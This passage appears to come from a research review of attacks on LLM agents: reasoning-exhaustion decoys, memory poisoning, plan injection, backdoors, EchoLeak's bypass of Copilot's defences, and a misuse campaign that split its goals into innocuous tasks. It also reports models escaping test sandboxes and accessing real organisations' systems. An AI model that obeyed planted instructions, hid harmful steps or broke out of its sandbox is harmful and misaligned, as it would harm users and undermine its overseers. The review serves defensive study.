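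T(n) = c(1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2

If c is 2,000, a run of 5 turns processes 30,000 tokens, while a run of 50 turns processes 2.55 million, or 85 times as many tokens for 10 times as many turns. Many providers charge less for text cached from earlier turns, so the bill rises less steeply than the token count.

If the software stops every run after 10 turns, the total can't exceed 110,000 tokens at this rate. But the cap doesn't limit how long the model reasons within a turn. If the model writes 20,000 extra tokens of reasoning in the first of five turns, the total rises from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. It rises to 130,000 if the software keeps the reasoning in the context, because the four later turns reread it.

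Agents also get stuck without any attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites studies in which models kept repeating the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary fact, and in which programming agents kept simulating the results of actions instead of taking them. A long run is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though the operator pays for the run either way.

### Telling an agent to repeat itself

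In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to cause loops by adding to the user's request an instruction to keep repeating an action. Most of their tests used an emulator, in which a language model simulated more than 300 tools across 144 tasks. The share of tasks that failed rose from 15.3 to 59.4 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1 to 32.1 percent with GPT-4, and from 10.5 to 88.1 percent with Claude-2.

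In these experiments, the attacker is a malicious user. Agents are supposed to follow instructions in the user's message, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that the model mistook data for a command. The attack also disrupts the user's own task, and it harms others only by increasing the operator's bill or tying up a shared service.

Zhang and colleagues then built two working agents, one that handled email and one that analysed data files, and moved the text to places where an outsider might plant it. They also tried to make the agents carry out a harmless but irrelevant action. The table gives success rates in percent:

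| Location of the text | Email agent: loop | Email agent: wrong action | Data agent: loop | Data agent: wrong action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | 90 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Incoming email or data file | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planted text rarely caused a loop. In an email, it was three times as likely to cause a single wrong action as a loop. In a data file, it had no effect, wherever the researchers put it. They suspect the email agent was easier to mislead because its job is to interpret what people write.

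The study counted an attack as successful if the task failed, judging this mainly from the agent's own account, with some manual checks. An agent that gave up after two turns therefore counted the same as one that ran until the software stopped it, and the results don't show how much computation the attacks wasted. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor version, in which fine-tuning teaches an agent to get stuck when it encounters a trigger.

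### Puzzles planted in what the agent reads

A user will notice a failed task, but probably not a correct answer that took longer than it should have. The *OverThink* attack (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by hiding a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that the agent will read. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning, which providers often hide, and then answers the user's question as usual.

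Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens the model produces for question q and retrieved material z. The attacker looks for altered material z* such that

R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z)

while the answer stays about the same and doesn't mention the decoy. In tests on OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and on DeepSeek-R1, a sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923, so how hard people find a problem is a poor guide to how long a model will spend on it.

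Kumar and colleagues report that the attack multiplied reasoning tokens by 13 on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, by 46 on SQuAD, a reading test, and by 12 on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles. These look like maximum values rather than averages, and the 12 for MuSR doesn't match the separate figures for its three tasks, which are at most 11, 8 and 7. A large multiple can also result from a small starting point. If a question normally takes 100 reasoning tokens, 46 times as many is 4,600, far fewer than the sudoku used.

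The current version of the study also covers the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. The researchers planted decoys in code, in the introductory files of software projects and in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of job. These decoys increased reasoning by up to 17 times, compared with up to 2.7 times for decoys in images.

Many applications charge users a flat fee or nothing, so the company running the application pays for the extra tokens. Kumar and colleagues put the price of GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens. If that model spent 20,000 tokens on a decoy, each visit to the page would cost the company $5.40, and a thousand visits would cost $5,400. At the $1.50 per million they quote for GPT-3.5, each visit would have cost $0.03.

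Later studies have extended this kind of attack. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) spreads the waste over a chain of tool calls, and argues that earlier work mostly forced one very long response. The attacker must control a tool, which makes this a supply-chain attack. *OTora* increases both the amount of reasoning and the number of tool calls while the agent still completes its task correctly, but Kumar and colleagues note that it needs repeated trials against the live agent.

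*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that slows a robot by placing text where its camera will see it. The paper reports that the text has to make the task seem to need more reasoning, because arbitrary text doesn't reliably slow the robot. Signs of overthinking appeared within the first 32 tokens of output. The attack uses these signs to rank candidate texts with little computation, and a defender could perhaps use them to cut the reasoning short.

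Researchers disagree about whether excess reasoning can stop a service from working or only make it expensive. The slides for *ThinkTrap* report that a malicious user can trigger unbounded output with a single crafted prompt, and that the attack can reduce a server's throughput to almost nothing or crash it, even under strict limits on the number of requests. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), think such attacks are unlikely to affect an agent's other users, because most agents rent their models from large providers that isolate customers from one another. Both claims could be right, since a company that runs a model on its own few servers has less protection than one that rents from OpenAI, although isolation wouldn't reduce the bill for the extra reasoning.

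### Missing limits in the agent's software

Luo and colleagues looked for a different weakness, in the ordinary code around the model. Their tool, AgentDoS, searches an agent's source code for places where a user's request can make the agent store data in memory or on disk without a proper limit. A language model then writes requests that reach those places, and the tool revises them until the agent stops responding or time runs out.

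AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, SuperAGI or AgentScope, are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacker is again a malicious user, who needs only the agent's normal web interface. Like the traffic replay by Zambare and colleagues, these attacks overload the machine without disrupting the agent's reasoning, so none of the 36 flaws is a reasoning loop.

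They do, however, resemble harmful sequences. One agent had a tool for downloading files, with a 30-second time limit that kept each file to about 300 megabytes. It also limited the number of requests in a session. But it never deleted the files, so a user could keep downloading more by starting new sessions, and 34 such downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk. Each is a normal request within the rules, and the agent is right to consider it harmless on its own.

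Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills the disk almost to its limit and then stops, so that the next honest user's request causes the crash. An investigator would find that user's request at the point of failure.

Each agent ran on the minimum hardware its developers specified, or on 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if they specified none. Larger servers would take longer to fill, but a flaw that never releases data would eventually fill them too.

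The reported number of flaws may be too low. Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 known flaws, or 94.7 percent. They found the other two by manually checking 103 places in the code that the tool had not flagged, about 5 percent of all such places. If the other unflagged places are similar, the tool missed around 40 flaws and found only about half of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two cases, but the 94.7 percent is almost certainly too high.

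Unlike a harmful sequence, this kind of flaw is fairly simple to fix, because the software doesn't need to infer what the user intends. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each working directory to 1 gigabyte, and it deletes the directory when the task ends. The developers who spoke to Luo and colleagues still found such limits hard to set. An agent reviewing scientific literature may need to download hundreds of papers, and a strict limit would stop it before it finished.

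## Experiments that corrupt memory or plant hidden triggers

The download flaw was dangerous because the agent never deleted its files, and text that an agent saves can also do damage later. A language model retains nothing from one run to the next, so many agents save notes about their users and past tasks and add the relevant ones to the context of each new run. Memory poisoning attacks put false or harmful content into those notes. That content can keep affecting the agent long after the user has closed the web page or email that carried it.

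### Writing, storage, retrieval and use

Suppose that on Monday the network agent reads in a forged maintenance note that traffic from a certain range of addresses always rises on Friday afternoons. It saves this as background knowledge. On Friday, a flood of traffic arrives from those addresses. The agent searches its memory, finds its own note and treats the rise as normal. A filter that checks Friday's inputs for injected text would not detect the attack, because the telemetry is accurate and contains no instructions.

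For this to work, the agent must write the false entry, the entry must survive any summarising or merging in storage, the agent must retrieve it for a later task, and the model must act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the process in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the memory at the start, U is the user's request with any attached document, and W is the process that decides what to write to memory. In a later conversation, R selects entries from the updated memory M′ to go with the new request U′, and the model G produces the answer or action y. The attacker controls only the document in U and has no access to the memory or the later conversation.

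The researchers paired 700 documents with false memories, of which 500 concerned the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 were meant to cause actions, such as sending exported files to an outside address. A crude attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.5 less than 5 percent of the time. The researchers then had one language model write attack texts and another criticise the failures, until they had a reusable text that could carry any false memory. When attacked with this text, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the false preferences and beliefs.

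The table gives the results, in percent, for memories aimed at actions. "Used" means the memory affected the agent's behaviour once it was in the context.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, related task | Used, related task | Retrieved, unrelated task | Used, unrelated task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 14 | 6 |
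| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 13 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 11 |

The chance that the whole attack works is roughly the product of the success rates of its three stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a related task, that is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4 percent. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages for each model, the full attack succeeded 3 to 66 percent of the time on related tasks and 0 to 5 percent on unrelated ones. Claude's rate was low almost entirely because it rarely stored the memory, though it usually acted on the memory once it was in context.

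The surrounding software also affected the result. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. When a separate program managed the memory, the rate for action memories fell from 91.5 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each. This shows that the live products were vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would work, since all of these attacks had already succeeded.

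Telling the model not to form memories from outside documents helped, but less so once the attacker adapted. The best-optimised version of this instruction cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored preferences and beliefs from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but an attack text revised against it raised the rate to 64.6 percent.

Earlier attacks were less practical. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), the Zombie Agents attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so software that removed duplicates would have stopped it. Many agents also store only selected facts and may discard the attacker's text, an obstacle that *MemPoison* (2026) addresses. Developers could make agents even more selective, but that could reduce performance. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that writing and retrieving memories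 aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

### One poisoned result in five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single piece of injected text through a series of later tasks. They added it once to a tool result in an agent's first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary banking, travel, office or Slack work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five open-source memory systems. Each cell gives the percentage for an ordinary injection, then the percentage for one that a stronger model had optimised for that memory system.

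| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Attack carried out in later tasks | Runs with at least one later attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 99 / 98 | 90 / 93 | 21 / 44 | 46 / 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 / 100 | 33 / 31 | 8 / 9 | 25 / 30 |
| Letta | 99 / 96 | 65 / 72 | 15 / 46 | 17 / 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 / 77 | 57 / 72 | 8 / 21 | 15 / 40 |
| Memora | 98 / 99 | 86 / 93 | 20 / 30 | 39 / 67 |

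Four of the systems stored nearly every injection, so the differences between them arose mostly after storage. Graphiti, for example, keeps a full record of each session but searches a set of short facts extracted from it. In one run the researchers inspected, the full record contained the attack word for word, but the search returned facts that did not include it.

The optimised texts led to an immediate attack in 4 to 26 percent of runs, which was lower than the rate in later tasks on every system. A security test that ended with the first session would therefore have missed much of the danger.

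These agents began with an empty memory, which probably overstates the risk to an agent in regular use. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that mixed tasks from all four areas and filled the memory with about 48 conversations before the poisoned result arrived. The agents stored the injection about as often as they had on the same mixed tasks without the earlier conversations, but they retrieved it less often and carried out the attack in only 0 to 5.3 percent of later tasks. The attack never succeeded with Letta, but 45 percent of runs with Memora included at least one attack, because each run contained many tasks.

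### How an agent entrenches its own mistake

A false memory can also produce more false memories, which Narajala and Narayan call a belief loop. In their example, an attacker plants a false exception to a security rule, and the agent relies on it to classify an unauthorised login as legitimate. The agent logs that conclusion and cites the log entry as evidence when a similar login occurs.

A little probability shows why this is hard to undo. Suppose the network agent starts with a 10 percent belief that the Friday traffic is harmless, which is odds of 1 to 9, and suppose a genuine record of harmless traffic should triple those odds. After reading the planted note, the agent's odds are 3 to 9, a belief of 25 percent. If it then logs two conclusions based on that note and later counts all three entries as independent evidence, the odds become:

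(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Its belief is now 75 percent, although it has learned nothing since the first note. Agents don't literally do this calculation, but one that can't tell where its memories came from could make the same mistake. Deleting the planted note wouldn't fix the mistake, because the two later entries would remain.

Yang and colleagues offer some experimental evidence of such loops. They distinguished persistence, where the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where it retrieves an entry that became poisoned in a later session. Their software left retrieved memories out of each new session record, so the poison could spread only through what the agent wrote or did, or through the memory system's rewriting of its entries.

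A later entry of this kind appeared in 18 to 40 percent of poisoned retrievals with ordinary injections and in 37 to 63 percent with optimised ones. The researchers suggest that several poisoned entries may make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, since an agent that obeys an attack more often will also leave more records of doing so. Deleting the later entries and rerunning the tasks would help settle the question.

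### Plans stored where an attacker can edit them

Some agents keep their plan or task history on the user's device or with an outside storage provider. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested direct edits to that record in two web agents running on GPT-4o. Browser-use has no separate planner and chooses one step at a time based on the user's goal and its own history. Agent-E has a separate planner and executor, and the planner reviews progress after each step.

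The researchers inserted steps of three kinds:

- **Non-contextual:** a step with no connection to the task, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search.
- **Task-aligned:** a step on the same subject as the task, such as recommending a particular grocery app for the recipe's ingredients.
- **Context-chained:** a series of steps that leads from the task to the attacker's aim. The agent looks for restaurants serving the dish, then looks up the user's address to find the nearest, then sends the address to the attacker's site.

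On 45 web tasks where the attacker wanted private data, Browser-use complied in 19 percent of runs with non-contextual steps, 31 percent with task-aligned steps and 63 percent with context-chained steps. Agent-E complied in 20.6 percent with task-aligned steps and 46 percent with context-chained steps. In a separate benchmark of Agent-E alone, privacy attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time with non-contextual steps, 35.6 percent with task-aligned steps and 53.3 percent with context-chained steps.

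Agent-E's planner rejected the non-contextual steps because it compared the stored plan with the user's request, and sending an address has nothing to do with searching for a recipe. But this comparison can only show whether a step suits the task, not who wrote it, so a malicious step that could plausibly belong to the plan gets through.

The planner's protection also depended on the task. Non-contextual injections never succeeded on factual questions but worked in 70.7 percent of opinion tasks. Task-aligned injections worked on 18.7 percent of factual questions and in 94.7 percent of opinion tasks. A planner can check a claim about which country has the most people, but it has much less evidence to check an opinion against. One successful injection, for example, put an instruction in the stored plan to name a certain song as the most influential tech product.

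The researchers emphasise that plan injection still worked after they added defences that sharply reduced ordinary prompt injection. This isn't very surprising, because one of the two defences tagged website content, and the attacker wrote directly to the plan instead. They also describe their attacker as restricted, since it can't alter the user's request or the web pages. But it can write to the agent's stored context, and in the web tasks a language model tailored each injection to what the agent was doing.

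They note that an attacker might get such access through, for example, malicious browser extensions or poorly secured storage. In one case, researchers found a DeepSeek database of chat histories open to the public. An attacker may also succeed without such access. Patlan and colleagues had earlier used prompt injection to poison the shared history of ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents, so that the agent later redirected other users' cryptocurrency transfers.

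### Backdoors in examples, training data and knowledge bases

An agent retrieves a poisoned memory whenever a later task resembles it, but a backdoor activates only when its trigger appears, such as an odd phrase in the user's request.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, planted one in the worked examples that developers put in an agent's instructions to show it how to plan. A poisoned example has the form:

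d̃ = [q̃, p_1, p_2, …, p_r, p*, ã]

Here q̃ is a sample request containing the trigger, p_1 to p_r are normal planning steps, p* is an extra step the attacker adds, and ã is the harmful action it leads to. The model learns the pattern from the examples without retraining. When a real request contains the trigger, the model adds the extra step to its plan and calls the attacker's tool.

This plan-of-thought backdoor succeeded in an average of 42.1 percent of tests across 13 models. Its success rate was 100 percent on GPT-4o, but only 17.5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.75 percent on Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral completed none of the ordinary tasks, so its low score is not a sign of safety. Claude's resistance is more convincing because it completed all of them.

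Memory poisoning succeeded only 7.9 percent of the time in the same benchmark, partly, perhaps, because a poisoned memory has to be retrieved before the model sees it, whereas the model always sees the examples in its instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues found higher rates in 2026, which suggests that the benchmark's attack was weak, rather than that memory is a safe place to keep plans.

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the data used to train the agent. In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) classified such backdoors by their outcome and by where the trigger appears. They point out that an agent's intermediate steps give an attacker many more possible aims than a single final answer would. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) instead added harmful entries to an agent's knowledge base and optimised a trigger so that the agent would retrieve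 those entries for any request containing it.

All of these experiments used models that are now old. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of the attacks on models from 2025. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of AgentPoison and BadChain against agents that write code, answer questions and drive a simulated car. BadChain is an earlier attack that uses poisoned reasoning examples in much the same way as the plan-of-thought backdoor.

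| Model | BadChain: code | BadChain: questions | BadChain: driving | AgentPoison: code | AgentPoison: questions | AgentPoison: driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 86.5 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.7 | 26.1 | 48.5 | 76.5 | 37.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.4 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 78.4 | 57.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.3 | 23.9 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 82.9 |

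Newer models therefore remained vulnerable, and poisoned retrieval generally worked better than poisoned examples. BadChain's average success rate of 10.4 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 understates the model's vulnerability because it omits a fourth task, web shopping, where the attack succeeded 97.4 percent of the time. Including that task would raise the average to 32.2 percent.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that accuracy scores won't reveal a backdoor, because agents can complete their tasks normally while under attack. The coding results support this, but some of the question-answering results don't fit the paper's definitions. One attack was supposed to make GPT-5-mini answer wrongly and reportedly succeeded in 93 percent of runs, yet the paper also lists the model as answering 57 percent correctly in the same runs.

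The study provides less evidence about backdoors planted during training. BadAgent, one such attack, succeeded 7 to 27 percent of the time on five open-weight models. However, the test software simulated each attack by altering one component while the agent ran, so these rates may poorly predict how often the attack would succeed on a model that an attacker had retrained.

### What each attacker needs

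The success rates below aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks and use different definitions of success. The access each attack requires matters at least as much as its success rate.

| What the attacker controls | How someone might get it | Measured success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document, page or tool result that the agent reads | Publish it or send it | 3–66% on related tasks (Pulipaka and colleagues); 0–5.3% of later tasks with a well-filled memory (Yang and colleagues) |
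| The agent's stored plan or history | Exposed database, storage provider, browser extension | 46–63% with context-chained steps (*Context manipulation attacks*) |
| The knowledge base, plus details of how its search works | Inside access | 28–95% on four models from 2025 (Feng and colleagues) |
| Worked examples, a tool, and a trigger in the user's request | Sell a prompt-writing service, add a tool to a public platform | 42% on average, 5–100% by model (*Agent Security Bench*) |
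| Training data, plus a trigger | Contaminate a dataset or distribute an altered model | 7–27% in a simulated test (Feng and colleagues) |

An attack that always works on GPT-4o may still be unlikely if it needs three kinds of access. The trigger is especially hard to arrange because users won't type a strange phrase by chance. The attacker must either alter their requests or pick a phrase common enough to come up naturally, and a common phrase makes the backdoor easier to notice. A poisoned memory doesn't have this problem because any related task can activate it.

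An attack with a low success rate can be a bigger threat if anyone can try it. If 1,000 assistants read a malicious page and each later handled a related task, a 3 percent success rate would produce about 30 harmful actions. Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the attacks in their survey succeed without access to the model's internals.

Zambare and colleagues rate the exploitability of knowledge base poisoning as Low. That is reasonable if the attacker must first get access to the agent's files, but too low for an assistant that writes its own memories from documents that strangers send it.

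## Reports from deployed agents, public contests and developers' tests

Laboratory experiments show only what an attack can do to an agent that researchers have set up for the purpose. Incident reports help show whether anyone uses such attacks in practice, and public contests and developers' own tests help show how well current commercial products resist them. Nearly all of these reports, contests and tests count every kind of prompt injection together, so they rarely record whether an attack worked by changing the agent's plan.

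### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains how an attacker could have taken private data from it by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack had to get past three defences:

1. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions. The attacker's email looked harmless and got through.
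2. Microsoft's software removed web links from Copilot's answers, which could otherwise carry data to an attacker. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one.
3. The browser loaded images automatically, but only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service, which an attacker could get to fetch an outside address, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own system.

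Without the third step, the attacker would have needed the user to click a link.

Researchers at Aim Labs found and demonstrated the flaw, and there are no known victims. Copilot only wrote an answer with private data in it and didn't follow a corrupted plan. The case is therefore good evidence that an outsider's text can get data out of a widely used product, but not that an outsider can steer a planner. *EchoLeak* calls it "a complete failure of the AI system's isolation mechanisms", which seems a little strong, because two of the three failures were gaps in ordinary web software that Microsoft could close without improving the model.

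### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack by a group that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

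The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. They also split their aims into small tasks that looked innocuous, as researchers have done in experiments. They therefore corrupted both the sequence of actions and Claude's understanding of their purpose. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and later investigated to determine what it was.

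GTG-1002 ran the agent and chose its goal, so its operators were malicious users in Chu's terms, and nobody hijacked an honest user's plan. Chu's survey excludes misuse by humans, but Chu still cites the campaign as real-world confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents' tools and outside components. The campaign shows that a goal split into parts can get past a commercial model's safety training. It is much weaker evidence of the danger to a company whose purchasing agent reads a poisoned web page.

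The 80 to 90 percent figure is also hard to check, because it comes from Anthropic and Paul, Weiss only repeats it. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group designations under another Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), so GTG-1002 is clearly not the only case of misuse. The list alone doesn't show how many of these groups used agents or how many split up their tasks.

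### Agents that left their test environments

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 had no outside attacker. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases, all unnoticed until that review, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

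These incidents were not planning exploitation. The developers were testing the models' hacking skills, and the models carried their attacks into systems outside the test. The incidents did have what Baek and colleagues call system impact, which most plan-injection experiments don't establish. They also make harmful runs harder to investigate, because a damaging sequence of actions doesn't prove that an attacker corrupted the agent.

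### What the incident record leaves out

Published incidents are too few and too selectively reported to show how often attacks occur. A company whose agent leaks data has little reason to publicise it and may never find out. Chu cites a study in which fewer than 20 percent of the enterprise deployments surveyed monitored behaviour across sessions. Security firms and AI developers, however, have good reasons to publicise a striking case. No count of real attempts therefore yet supports the High likelihood rating that Zambare and colleagues give to attacks on planning.

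Researchers also use the word "incident" loosely. Chu's survey begins with three "production incidents", but describes each as something that *can* happen, such as a document corrupting an agent's memory, and gives no date, company or loss. It later compares five documented attacks with OWASP's categories, but only two are real-world incidents. In one, a tool server sent blind copies of emails to an outsider. The other was a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that let a project file make it run an attacker's code.

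The email case shows that an attack may not need to corrupt the agent's plan. The tool itself was malicious, so the data would have leaked even if the agent had planned correctly, chosen the right tool and written the right message. Checking only the plan would not have revealed the attack.

### Public contests

Contests avoid the problem of companies' silence about attacks by paying people to attack agents openly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public challenge on an online platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants competed for prize money by trying to make agents break their rules. In one published example, a participant leads an assistant over several messages into making an unauthorised tool call and disclosing another patient's medical records. The participant acts as a malicious user, who can respond to whatever the agent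 writes, whereas an outsider who plants text in a web page usually can't.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from a later contest on indirect prompt injection. The attacks target 41 behaviours by agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. The researchers removed duplicates and sampled up to nine attacks for each pairing of a model with a behaviour, though some pairings had fewer than nine and some had none.

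Every attack in this benchmark had already worked on at least one model. Replaying the attacks against a new model usefully measures how well old attacks carry over, but it doesn't estimate what share of real attempts would succeed. The researchers withheld most of the attack texts from the public, but gave each participating developer the complete data on its own models to help make them more robust. A model might then resist these attacks partly because they had become familiar. Ye and colleagues found that such resistance offers little protection against new forms of attack.

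*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a contest with 10 models, five defences and tasks from AgentDojo. The top seven competitors won between $250 and $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful text for a challenge received another $200. An entry counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The study's automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task, so comparing the two success rates directly would understate how well the human attackers did. The bonus for short texts is less realistic than the requirement to complete both tasks, because criminals have no particular reason to be brief, and the winning entries may look unlike anything they would write.

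Contests attract skilled people, let them try repeatedly and remove the risk of prosecution, so their results represent determined attackers better than average ones. The success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because many attempts are just exploration. If participants made 5,000 attempts on one agent and 1 percent worked, the rate would seem low, but the agent would have failed 50 times.

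AgentDojo's scoring rules also count an entry that rewrote the agent's whole plan the same as one that triggered a single tool call. Someone would have to read the execution traces of the successful entries to tell which mechanism each one used.

Some developers now use these contests to test models before release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan injection test and a public bug bounty among the outside checks on Beam, the company's first open-weight model.

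### What developers measure

AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, technical documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. The figures for Opus 5 therefore give a rough idea of how Anthropic's newest Opus model performs on these tests.

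Those figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark that allows the attacker up to 15 attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes most of them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the one for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
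| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

With one attempt, the attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts against Sol, at least one succeeded 20.0 percent of the time, just over half the 38 percent expected if each attempt had an independent 3.1 percent chance. This is probably because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and rarely in others. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the independent calculation implies, but an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario can expect to succeed there much more often than average.

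In the table, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was the hardest to attack. Dong and colleagues found that more capable combinations of planners and executors were easier to attack, but the studies gave their attackers different powers, so the results don't contradict each other outright. Developers can also make their cheaper models more resistant to attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

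### Safeguards, attempts and settings

Results for the same model can vary enormously with the setting. Early in 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, and no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. The technology news site VentureBeat contrasts this with a test in which the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on:

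| Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| 200 | On | 57.1% |

A company needs the figure for its own agent's setting, measured over a realistic number of attempts. Quoted alone, the coding result would make the model look immune and the worst figure would make it look hopeless.

Attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without safeguards. With Anthropic's safeguards on, The Decoder reports no successes in 129 scenarios. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3 percent would produce no successes about one time in 20. The sample isn't random, and attackers will look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't test. Agents that other companies build on the same model may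 also lack the safeguards.

Anthropic tested an earlier browser agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. It wrote at the time that even a 1 percent success rate was a meaningful risk. Schneier takes a similar view of Opus 5. He considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

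A model that resists attacks from outsiders can still obey a malicious user. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. It also helped with harmless and dual-use security work at the highest rate, and the two results may be connected. GTG-1002 needed the kind of compliance that these tests measure, because it operated the model itself and had no use for an injection hidden in a web page.

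TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found low failure rates when attacks arrived directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and external content. The higher rates matter more for the network agent, which reads telemetry and maintenance notes all day and may rarely chat.

### Who runs the tests

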